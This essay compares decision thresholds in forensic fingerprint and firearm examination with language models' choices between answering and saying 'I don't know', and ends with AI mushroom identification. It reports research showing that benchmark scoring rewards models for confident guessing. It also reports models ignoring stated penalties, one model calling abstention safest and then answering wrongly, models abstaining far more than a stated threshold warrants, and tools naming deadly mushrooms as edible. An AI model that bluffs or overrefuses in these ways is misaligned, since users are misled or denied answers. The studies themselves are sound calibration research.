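Lowering the cutoff from 3 to 2.5 gives the police 38% more correct identifications but 4.6 times as many false ones, because the cutoff moves into a part of the non-matching curve that rises steeply. The extra identifications are the weakest, though a jury would hear the same word, "identification", for all of them. The extra ones include 19% of the matching pairs and 0.49% of the non-matching pairs, so their weight as evidence is only about 39 to 1.

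How much the choice of cutoff matters depends on the other evidence. If the odds that the suspect left the print were even beforehand, an identification would raise the probability to 99.7% with the stricter cutoff and 99.1% with the looser one. If the odds were instead 1 to 100, the probabilities would be 79% and 53%.

Thompson fitted a version of the model to the 2011 test that allows the scores of matching pairs to vary more widely. He estimated that the participants' cutoff was 2.97 standard deviations above the average score for non-matching pairs, which gives an identification a weight of about 500 to 1. With a cutoff of 2.75, the weight would be about 250 to 1, and with a cutoff of 2.0, it would be only 38.7 to 1.

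Hearing that the suspect has confessed could lower an examiner's cutoff. A confession is good evidence of guilt, but it doesn't affect how alike two prints from different people are likely to look. An examiner who is undecided about a pair may still feel safer calling it an identification. The jury then hears about both and may treat them as independent evidence, even though the confession helped produce the identification. Thompson calls this the "criminalist's paradox", in which the examiner may be right more often while the court is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

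He also modelled a simple court that relies on one eyewitness and one fingerprint comparison, and he treated convicting an innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If 10% of suspects were guilty, the best cutoff he tried was the strictest, 3.5. If half were guilty, the best was 3.0, close to his estimate for the 2011 participants. If 90% were guilty, the best was the loosest, 1.75. This is a reason to adjust the cutoff to the strength of the other evidence, just as a bird reviewer asks for less proof of a common species.

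Thompson advises against it, for good reasons. Examiners learn about the other evidence mainly from police and prosecutors, whose account may be one-sided, and weighing the whole case is the court's job. A bird reviewer makes the final decision on a record, whereas an examiner supplies one piece of evidence for others to combine with the rest. Examiners would do better to keep a constant threshold that the court knows. At present the court can't know it, because little information is available about the thresholds examiners use in real cases. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has recommended slipping test prints into ordinary casework so that examiners don't know when they are being tested.

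### How much examiners differ

In the 2011 test, examiners committed to an answer on between 15% and 64% of the matching pairs they saw, with an average of 37% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With about 69 matching pairs per examiner, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of at most about 6 points, so most of the variation probably reflects real differences between examiners.

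*A Method For Quantifying Individual Decision Thresholds Of Latent Print Examiners* (Luby, 2023) separates these differences from the difficulty of the prints. The method resembles the scoring of school exams in which pupils answer different sets of questions. It estimates a difficulty for each pair of prints and a set of tendencies for each examiner, and it treats the decision to abstain as separate from the choice between identification and exclusion. Luby finds that examiners differ mostly in whether they judge a latent print worth comparing and in how readily they say "inconclusive", and less in what they think the evidence points to.

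An examiner can also change their mind about the same pair of prints. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the participants on 25 pairs each had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". One would expect this if many of those pairs had scores close to a cutoff.

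Aggadi and colleagues tried to measure personal thresholds more directly. They showed 56 examiners a latent print beside a matching exemplar, revealing the latent print in 13 steps, starting with a small piece, and asking for a conclusion at each step. For one of the two prints they used, one examiner made an identification at every step, while six never made one, even when they could see the whole print.

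Examiners who reported more stress, or a stronger dislike of uncertainty, made more identifications across the whole experiment. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.31, so each trait accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, and the researchers did not correct for testing several relationships. All the pairs matched, so every identification was correct. As with the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia, examiners who make more identifications may be less cautious or may be better at seeing the agreement. Only non-matching pairs could distinguish these explanations, and false identifications are so rare that the experiment would have needed a very large number of such pairs.

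### What a longer list of answers changes

With only three conclusions available, an examiner who sees considerable but incomplete agreement must either claim too much or say nothing useful. Some forensic scientists have therefore proposed two more conclusions, "support for common source" and "support for different sources". In an experiment that tested this proposal, examiners made 60 comparisons each, using either the traditional three conclusions or a longer list. Those with the longer list became more cautious about identification. They tended to use "support for common source" both for pairs that they would otherwise have identified on weaker evidence and for the more promising pairs that they would have called inconclusive.

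Busey and Coon (2023), in *Not all identification conclusions are equal*, publish the answers to each pair from an experiment of this kind. Adding them up for the 30 matching pairs, and leaving out "no value" decisions, gives these shares:

| Answer to matching pairs | Three answers offered | Five answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 53% | 47% |
| Support for common source | not offered | 19% |
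| Inconclusive | 41% | 23% |
| Support for different sources | not offered | 7% |
| Exclusion | 6% | 4% |

The prints were no harder for the second group, but a smaller share of its answers were identifications. So the threshold for an identification depends partly on what other answers the examiner can give. This fits the threshold formula, in which a more useful way to abstain raises the threshold.

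The new answer also preserves information. Examiners gave "support for common source" for 19% of the matching pairs and about 2% of the non-matching ones, so it was roughly ten times as likely for a match. That is weak evidence compared with an identification, but it could give detectives a lead that "inconclusive" would not. It is unclear whether the longer list also prevents false identifications. Examiners made four in about 850 answers to non-matching pairs when they had three options, and two in about 400 when they had five. The rates are almost the same, and there are far too few errors to compare them.

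Even a more cautious "identification" covers evidence of very different strengths. Busey and Coon estimate the strength for each pair from how strongly the examiners as a group leaned towards a match. For pairs that most examiners identified on the three-answer scale, the estimates range from about 6 to 1 to more than 100,000 to 1. For the weakest of these pairs, 16 of 30 examiners said "identification", 7 "inconclusive" and 7 "exclusion". Two examiners drawn at random from that group, checking each other's work blind, would both have identified the pair about 28% of the time, and their laboratory could then have reported it in the same words as a perfect print. The estimates assume that agreement among experts is a good guide to the strength of the evidence, but it isn't if the experts share a mistaken belief.

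### Whether an inconclusive finding is an error

Courts want to know how often examiners are wrong, but researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive findings. Some count them all as right, because the examiner has said nothing false. Others leave them out of the calculation as neither right nor wrong. A third group argues that they may be errors, since the prints did come from either the same source or different ones, and a competent examiner might have been able to tell which.

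The 2025 fingerprint test can be scored in all three ways. Out of every 1,000 responses to non-matching pairs, 2 were false identifications, 698 were correct exclusions and 129 were inconclusive. Setting aside the rest, which were "no value", leaves 829 comparisons. If inconclusive findings count as correct, the error rate is 2/829, or 0.2%. If they count as neither correct nor wrong, it is 2/700, or 0.3%. If they count as wrong, it is (2 + 129)/829, or 15.8%. For matching pairs, the figures per 1,000 responses were 626 correct identifications, 42 false exclusions and 175 inconclusive findings.

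| Inconclusive findings count as | Error rate, non-matching pairs | Error rate, matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| Neither | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Wrong | 15.8% | 25.7% |

The first two rules give similar results here because most examiners reached a conclusion on most pairs. Under the third rule, the error rate for non-matching pairs is more than 60 times as high, although examiners identified no additional innocent people. If abstentions count as errors, "no value" decisions arguably should too, which would raise the two rates to about 30% and 37%.

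An examiner who wants a good score can also exploit each rule. If inconclusive findings count as right, an examiner who never answers has a perfect record. If they are left out, an examiner can score better by answering only the easiest pairs. If they count as wrong, guessing can only help. Language model benchmarks that mark "I don't know" as a mistake have the same problem.

The dispute is sharpest over firearms, where examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) finds fault with how researchers designed and analysed every accuracy test in that field. Luby and Kadane reanalysed the bullet comparisons from one of the larger tests, which had 173 participants. Examiners reached no conclusion in 22% of their responses to bullets from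 the same gun, compared with 66% for bullets from different guns.

Part of the reason is that some laboratories, including the FBI's, don't let examiners exclude a gun on the basis of fine marks alone unless they have the gun itself. The FBI's own examiners did not take part, but other participants may have worked under similar policies. Luby and Kadane therefore separate the examiners who made at least one exclusion from fine marks from those who made none. For bullets from different guns, the three rules give these error rates:

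| Inconclusive findings count as | Examiners who made such exclusions | Examiners who made none |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Neither | 1.8% | 100% |
| Wrong | 58% | 100% |

The second group never excluded a non-matching bullet, so its only definite answers about such bullets were a few false identifications. The middle row shows 100% because it leaves out the inconclusive findings and counts only those mistakes. Counting inconclusive findings as correct would hide the fact that these examiners could never clear an innocent suspect's gun. An inconclusive finding may even harm the suspect, since Luby and Kadane cite evidence that prosecutors may present one as a sign of guilt.

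Luby and Kadane propose counting only some inconclusive findings against examiners. They imagine a test with eight examiners and four pairs, in which a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two examiners say "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, the abstentions reflect those two people, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible. If all eight say "inconclusive" about the same pair and answer the other three, the abstentions reflect the pair that the researchers chose.

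Real results fall in between, so the method calculates how much the rate of inconclusive findings varies between examiners and how much it varies between pairs. It then counts a percentage of the inconclusive findings against the examiners, equal to their share of the total variation. For non-matching fingerprints in the 2011 test, this share was 20%. Inconclusive findings were 21% of comparisons, and adding 20% of them to the false identifications gives what Luby and Kadane call a "failure rate" of about 4%. For matching fingerprints, the examiners' share was only 7%, and the failure rate was about 11%. For bullets from different guns, the failure rate was 51% even among the examiners who made exclusions, because they disagreed so much about when to abstain.

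This method improves on treating all abstentions alike, and it identifies where a profession most needs a common standard. But it measures disagreement, which is only loosely related to error. If every examiner were too timid to answer an easy pair, the method would attribute their inconclusive findings to the pair. Its results can also be unstable when nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer, because there is very little variation to divide up. For the firearms examiners who made no exclusions, a simple calculation from the observed answers gives a failure rate of 26%, while the preferred statistical model gives 99.5%.

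Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, objects that an inconclusive finding is an abstention, which cannot be false. Calling it an error assumes that the examiner should have given a different answer, which is a value judgement. He also warns against describing a pair of prints as inconclusive, because the word describes the examiner's finding, not the prints. He would rather abandon the three conclusions and have examiners report how strongly the features they observed support one explanation over the other. Courts could then combine that strength with the other evidence, although, as Thompson notes, nobody has adequately tested whether examiners' estimates of that strength are trustworthy.

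An abstention can be a failure even though, as Biedermann rightly says, it isn't a false statement. An examiner who abstains on everything is useless, and one who abstains only when the answer might help the defence is worse. The best practice under the present system is to publish false identifications, false exclusions, inconclusive findings and "no value" decisions separately, as the 2025 fingerprint test does. Anyone who needs a single score can then weight each category. If abstentions score zero and false identifications are penalised much more heavily than false exclusions, a cautious examiner would score better than a reckless one, and a skilled examiner better than one who never answers. Lawyers and the public should have as much say in setting the penalties as forensic scientists, because the penalties determine how many guilty people the courts should be willing to miss to protect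 an innocent one.

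## Language models told how sure to be before answering

A fingerprint examiner whose inconclusive findings all count as mistakes can only gain by guessing. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are in the same position when developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They propose stating in each question how sure the model must be to answer, and scoring it accordingly.

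### Why the usual scoring rewards guessing

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, usually give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly therefore earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", and guessing scores better on average even when the chance of being right is smaller still. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

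Some of the errors start earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. Developers could then train it to abstain on such questions, but that would lower its score on most benchmarks. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave dates in January, June and July, although his birthday is in autumn.

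OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, published a comparison of two of its models alongside the preprint. It tested them on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. Both models are now old, but the comparison still clearly shows how the scoring rule can change the ranking. The lower half of the table shows the points each model would earn per 100 questions under different penalties for a wrong answer.

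| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. But it also gave 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so it keeps its lead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points. Once the penalty reaches 1 point, even the more cautious model scores lower than it would by declining every question. Neither model was told about a penalty, so the lower rows show how the answers they gave would have scored, and they might have behaved differently if told.

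### Putting the target in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. The penalties of 1, 3 and 9 in the table therefore correspond to targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but that penalty gives a threshold of only 67%. A target of zero restores the usual scoring.

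American college entrance tests once penalized wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams still do. The newer part of the proposal is to state the confidence target in every question, in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more often will win when the penalty is small and one that declines more often will win when it is large, so developers will argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty lets one model, in principle, do best at every target by adjusting its answers. The test is then fair even if the targets are arbitrary, just as an exam is fair if the candidates know the marking scheme.

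With a single *t*, the proposal treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad. This would not suit a forager whose mushroom might be either a harmless lookalike or a death cap, since mistaking the death cap for the lookalike could be fatal. The researchers accept that a penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user.

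### Whether models obey a stated threshold

The most detailed test so far is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). It tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. All four are older models that answered without reasoning at length first. The experiment had four phases.

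In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice, then used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match the model's accuracy more closely. The rescaled probabilities measured each model's confidence before it could abstain.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its right answers fell by 337, from 637 to 300, and its wrong answers fell by 229, from 363 to 134. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Of the answers it still gave, 69.1% were right, up from 63.7%, so it was not very good at picking out its own mistakes.

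Each model behaved as if it had a confidence threshold for answering, although nobody had stated one. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, DeepSeek at 74% and Gemma at 38%. These operative thresholds differed widely even though the instructions were identical.

The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. The researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on questions where its confidence was high with its activity where confidence was low. They then added the difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while it responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that confidence drives the decision to abstain, at least in Gemma.

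In the fourth phase, the researchers gave the model a confidence threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They told the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if its estimate exceeded the threshold. Otherwise it should choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" for help.

All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but none followed the instruction exactly. The table shows how three of them behaved on questions where their measured confidence was 80%. The last column follows from the curves that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to the results.

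| | Stated threshold at which it abstains half the time | Abstains when the stated threshold is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect obedience | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 53% |

DeepSeek's switching point was close to the right place, but its behaviour changed so gradually that it still abstained on a third of the questions it should have answered easily. GPT-4o was much too cautious at this level of confidence. The offer of an oracle may partly explain this, since abstaining is worth more when a better judge will answer instead. The extra caution made GPT-4o's remaining answers only slightly more accurate, by about one percentage point for each ten-point rise in the threshold.

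The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often Gemma abstained. With the text that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of that text. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, where it should always abstain.

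For the main experiment, Kumaran and colleagues chose the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention at that threshold. Gemma's row in the table therefore shows the result of a well-chosen wording, and a developer who wrote one sensible instruction could easily have got a much weaker result. The researchers also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. So the study shows that some models can use their confidence to follow a threshold, but it can't show how common this is.

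### Severe penalties that changed very little

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told each model the penalty for a wrong answer and left it to work out how sure it had to be to answer. They tested 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025 on three sets of questions. "I don't know" scored zero, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

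The models almost never abstained on school mathematics problems, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions at any penalty, although 6% to 36% of the answers were wrong. With 6% wrong and a penalty of 100, a model loses about five points per question, while one that always abstained would lose nothing.

The models were more cautious on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them when the instructions mentioned no penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models abstained more on these hard questions when the penalty was high, but the increase was far smaller than the penalty warranted.

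A model that never abstains may be ignoring the penalty, or it may be overconfident and more than 99% sure of every answer. The experiment didn't measure confidence, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations in general. In one transcript, though, DeepSeek-V3 seems to have ignored the penalty. Given an ambiguous question about salaries and a penalty of 5, it wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

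A prompt alone got GPT-4o to abstain on more than half of the questions in the second phase of the Kumaran experiment, so Mohamadi and colleagues go too far in concluding that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. The Kumaran questions were harder for GPT-4o than the medical ones, and the instructions stressed being safe. The instructions in the penalty experiment were to "provide an answer" that maximised the expected reward, which may have discouraged abstaining. A threshold in plain words also seems easier to follow than a penalty that a model has to convert into one.

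### What a better prompt can do

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get as much as possible from the prompt alone. Their prompt asks the model to report its confidence with each answer, states the score for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Answering earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, where *p* is the probability of being right, so it scores better than "I don't know" only when *p* is above 70%.

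A model can lower its error rate simply by refusing more often. To test whether each model abstained on the right questions, the researchers made it give its best guess on every question it had declined. The results for GPT-5 mini, on questions that included many obscure facts, show why these guesses are needed.

| Instructions to GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Likely mistakes withheld | Right answers kept |
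|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The simple instruction to admit uncertainty gave the lowest error rate, but it also discarded more than half of the right answers. I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones better, but it did not set the threshold for answering where the payoffs implied. If the model had answered only when it was more than 70% certain, more than 70% of its answers should have been right, and about 64% were. Its answers earned about 0.29 points each on average, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, which earned 0.4 points each time.

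More extreme payoffs confirm that the model wasn't using them to calculate when to answer. In a version without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. The model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% certain, but the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, the share fell to 28.5%. But with 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, the model should never have answered. It still answered some questions, so the announced payoffs acted as a general encouragement to abstain.

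A much simpler method is to collect an answer and a stated confidence for every question and keep only the most confident answers, rather than letting the model decide when to abstain. With the same number of answers kept, this gave GPT-5 mini a slightly lower error rate than I-CALM (32% compared with 36%). I-CALM was slightly better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better on the small model Llama 3 8B. Llama accounts for most of the 28.7% average improvement in how well abstentions were targeted. I-CALM is worth trying for anyone who can't retrain a model, but it doesn't make a stated threshold reliable.

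### Training a model to follow a threshold

Developers can also change the training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ordinary scoring for problems with checkable answers gives no credit for abstaining, so it encourages guessing, as the benchmarks do. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the scoring for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters.

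Wu and colleagues first applied the proposal by Kalai and colleagues directly in training. For each problem, they picked a target *t* at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). This failed because the trained model abstained about equally often whatever target the prompt stated, and it abstained too much even at a target of zero. They attribute the failure to a noisy training signal. The size of the penalties probably contributed, since one problem in a hundred carried a penalty of 99 or more, enough to outweigh the signal from many ordinary problems.

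Their second method removes the target from the prompt. It works as follows:

1. The model solves the problem and states its confidence, *s*, that the answer is right.
2. A separate program compares *s* with a target *t*. It shows the answer if *s* is at least *t*, and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know".
3. To keep the penalties small, the program scores a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 2*t* − 1. Answering is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so it still pays to answer only when *p* is above *t*.
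4. The reward for the attempt is the average of these scores over all targets from 0 to 1.

The average in the last step has a simple form. A right answer earns 2*s* − *s*², and a wrong one loses *s*². If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

2*ps* − *s*²,

which is highest when *s* equals *p*. Suppose the true probability is 60%. Stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating either 90% or 30% earns 0.27. Bluffing and false modesty both cost points. An honest model earns *p*² on average, so becoming better at the problems pays too.

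After training on mathematics, the model solved 39.5% of a test of 100 very hard competition problems. The same model solved 36.1% after ordinary training, so the new reward did not reduce its ability. The model stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time, up from 79% with ordinary training. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, solved 68% of the problems but was more confident in the right answer only 71% of the time. With a target of 50%, the trained model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 78% of the problems, twice the share for ordinary training.

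The skill only partly carried over to other subjects. On SimpleQA, the small model got only 5.8% of the questions right. Its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56% before the training, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 46 percentage points. With so few right answers, nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence. At a target of 50%, the model would have given wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

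The training improved both the ranking and the calibration on new subjects, but a user who set a threshold of 50% would still have been badly misled. These figures are too weak to support Wu and colleagues' claim to have proved that calibration is a skill independent of knowledge. Anyone who wants to rely on a threshold for medical questions would need to check the model's confidence on medical questions.

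Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a set amount between 0 and 20. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model should have answered when it was at least 95% sure, but it learned to abstain on everything. Each model also has only one threshold, so users with different stakes need different models.

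Their work also shows how easily a user can undo a threshold by asking again. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that abstains the first time may answer the next. The researchers took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and gave it each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% of the puzzles to 0.5%. Right answers rose by 15 percentage points and wrong ones by about 4, so roughly 79% of the extra answers were right. Asking again was therefore worthwhile at the 50% threshold the model was trained for, but someone who needed 90% certainty would have been better off accepting the first "I don't know".

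### What a low guessing rate can hide

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how readily models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, including abstentions. For the two OpenAI models of 2025, the same calculation on SimpleQA gives 26/(26 + 52), or 33%, for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 75/(75 + 1), or 99%, for o4-mini.

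Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The same calculation gives a rate of about 8% for GPT-5 mini, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and almost zero for Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2% of the questions.

The rate leaves out the right answers, so these figures do not rank the models by how well they detect their own limits. As an example, two invented models each face 100 questions.

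| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 5 | 63 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 10% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 19% |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 45 | −33 |

Model B has a far lower hallucination rate than Model A, yet its answers are wrong nearly four times as often, and at a penalty of 9 it loses points while Model A gains them. A model can have a high hallucination rate even when its threshold for answering is well placed. For example, a well-calibrated model that was 97% sure of every answer should answer everything at a target of 90%. It would get 3% wrong and never abstain, so its hallucination rate would be 100%.

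A low rate also doesn't show which questions a model declined. GPT-5 mini's rate was only 8%, but forced second guesses revealed that it had withheld more than half of the right answers it could have given. The rate doesn't show whether a model can change its threshold, either. A very cautious model might suit a pharmacist's assistant but frustrate someone solving a crossword. The important test for an AI meant to serve both is whether it answers more freely when the stated target is lower, and whether its answers at each target are right as often as the target requires.

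### When nobody states a threshold

People rarely tell a chatbot to answer only if it is more than 90% certain. A model could therefore do very well on tests that state a required level of certainty and still guess freely in everyday use.

The company that builds a service on a model can often state the target for the user. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the instruction could go in the system message, which a company writes and users normally don't see. The maker of a medical app knows more about the harm a wrong dose can do than a model can infer from a one-line question. But the company has to check that its wording works, since seven of the 20 paraphrases failed with Gemma. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single target that suits every question, because some mistakes do more harm than others.

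A second reply is that a model can report its confidence and let the reader decide how much is enough. With the training method of Wu and colleagues, a user could set that threshold after the model has answered. They also trained a version that marks the doubtful steps of a solution instead of withholding all of it. Reporting confidence helps a reader who can weigh a 60% chance. It helps less if the reader skips the percentage and reads only the answer, and it does harm if the percentages are inflated.

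People can also infer from the situation how sure they need to be, without anyone stating a threshold. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a claim. A friend who recently filed one in the same court may reasonably answer, but a friend who has only watched courtroom dramas should say "I don't know". A model might likewise learn to demand more certainty for a question about a drug dose than for one about a film. The 11 older models showed little sign of this. None of them abstained on any medical exam question, though an exam question is a weak cue that anyone's health is at stake.

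The objection is right that stated targets won't settle how a model should behave when nobody sets one. But a model still has a threshold without a stated target. Under the same vague advice to be safe, Gemma's was about 38% and GPT-4o's about 77%, and nothing suggests that anyone chose either figure. A developer who tests a model at several stated targets can at least find out whether it can follow one, and then choose the default deliberately.

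## AI models that name mushrooms from photographs

People who send a chatbot a photograph of a mushroom rarely say how sure the answer must be, and they may not mention that they plan to eat the mushroom. In July 2026, a family of three in Guizhou, China, cooked wild mushrooms that an AI tool had called non-toxic, and all three fell ill. *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026) reports the case and explains how such tools work. The software finds the species whose labelled photographs most resemble the new picture, then looks up whether that species is poisonous. It can't detect poison, so a wrong name can lead to a wrong verdict on safety.

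Foragers have a strict norm for naming mushrooms, so we can compare human and AI thresholds directly. But foragers have one large advantage in that they can examine the mushroom in hand.

### Tests of identification apps

Phone apps were naming mushrooms before chatbots could. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three of them on 78 specimens that people had sent to the poisons centre and botanic gardens in Victoria, Australia. The best app named 49% correctly and the other two 35% each. The three apps correctly named between 27% and 67% of the death caps.

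The Belgian study *The identification of mushrooms from pictures by mycologists versus an online identification* (Moens, Van Baelen and colleagues, October 2020) tested an online tool on photographs from calls to Belgian and French poison centres. The researchers accepted the tool's answer only if it reported at least 66.7% certainty. With the original photographs, it reached that level for 13 of 162 mushrooms, and 10 of the 13 names were right (77%). After the researchers resized the pictures, it reached that level for 51. The paper reports that 27 of those names were right (53%), but its separate figures for toxic and non-toxic mushrooms add up to 33 (65%). Both percentages are below 66.7%, so the tool was overconfident on the resized pictures.

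In eight of the 51 answers, the tool gave a toxic mushroom the name of a non-toxic or edible species. In another 32, it gave a non-toxic mushroom the name of a non-toxic species. So a fifth of the 40 mushrooms it in effect identified as harmless were toxic. Toxic species are probably more common in calls to poison centres than in foragers' baskets, but a threshold of two-thirds was still far too low for deciding what to eat.

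A more recent study, in the journal npj Science of Food, tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. The newspaper reports that the apps rank possible matches by probability but show only one name, so users can't tell whether that match had a probability of 95% or 30%.

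In the study of 12 tools, accuracy fell sharply when a mushroom was still a button, was partly hidden by undergrowth, or had been cleaned for the kitchen. The foraging author Merriwether is more positive about mushroom apps and thinks they have an easier task than plant apps, which must recognise a plant from seedling to maturity, though mushrooms also change as they grow.

### Forced to name a species

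In September 2026, the company Quesma published a test, including its code, that asked chat models to identify 55 edible and poisonous species in 1,040 photographs. The photographs came from FungiTastic, the benchmark that sets a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible. Experts had verified the labels, in some cases with DNA sequencing. Quesma told each model to reply with only the five most likely Latin names, so a reply that followed the instructions could not include a warning.

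Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. Its first answer was right for 65% of the photographs, and its list of five answers included the right species for 85%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 54% and 73%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51% and 70%. The photographs are public, so some models may have been trained on them, and those models would do worse on new photographs.

Many of the mistakes were harmless. The models named the hornbeam bolete correctly only 9% of the time, but 73% of the answers were other edible species. The results for some deadly species were much more dangerous:

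| Species in the photograph | Named correctly | Named as an edible species | Edible species named, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | Field mushroom |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | Fairy ring champignon |

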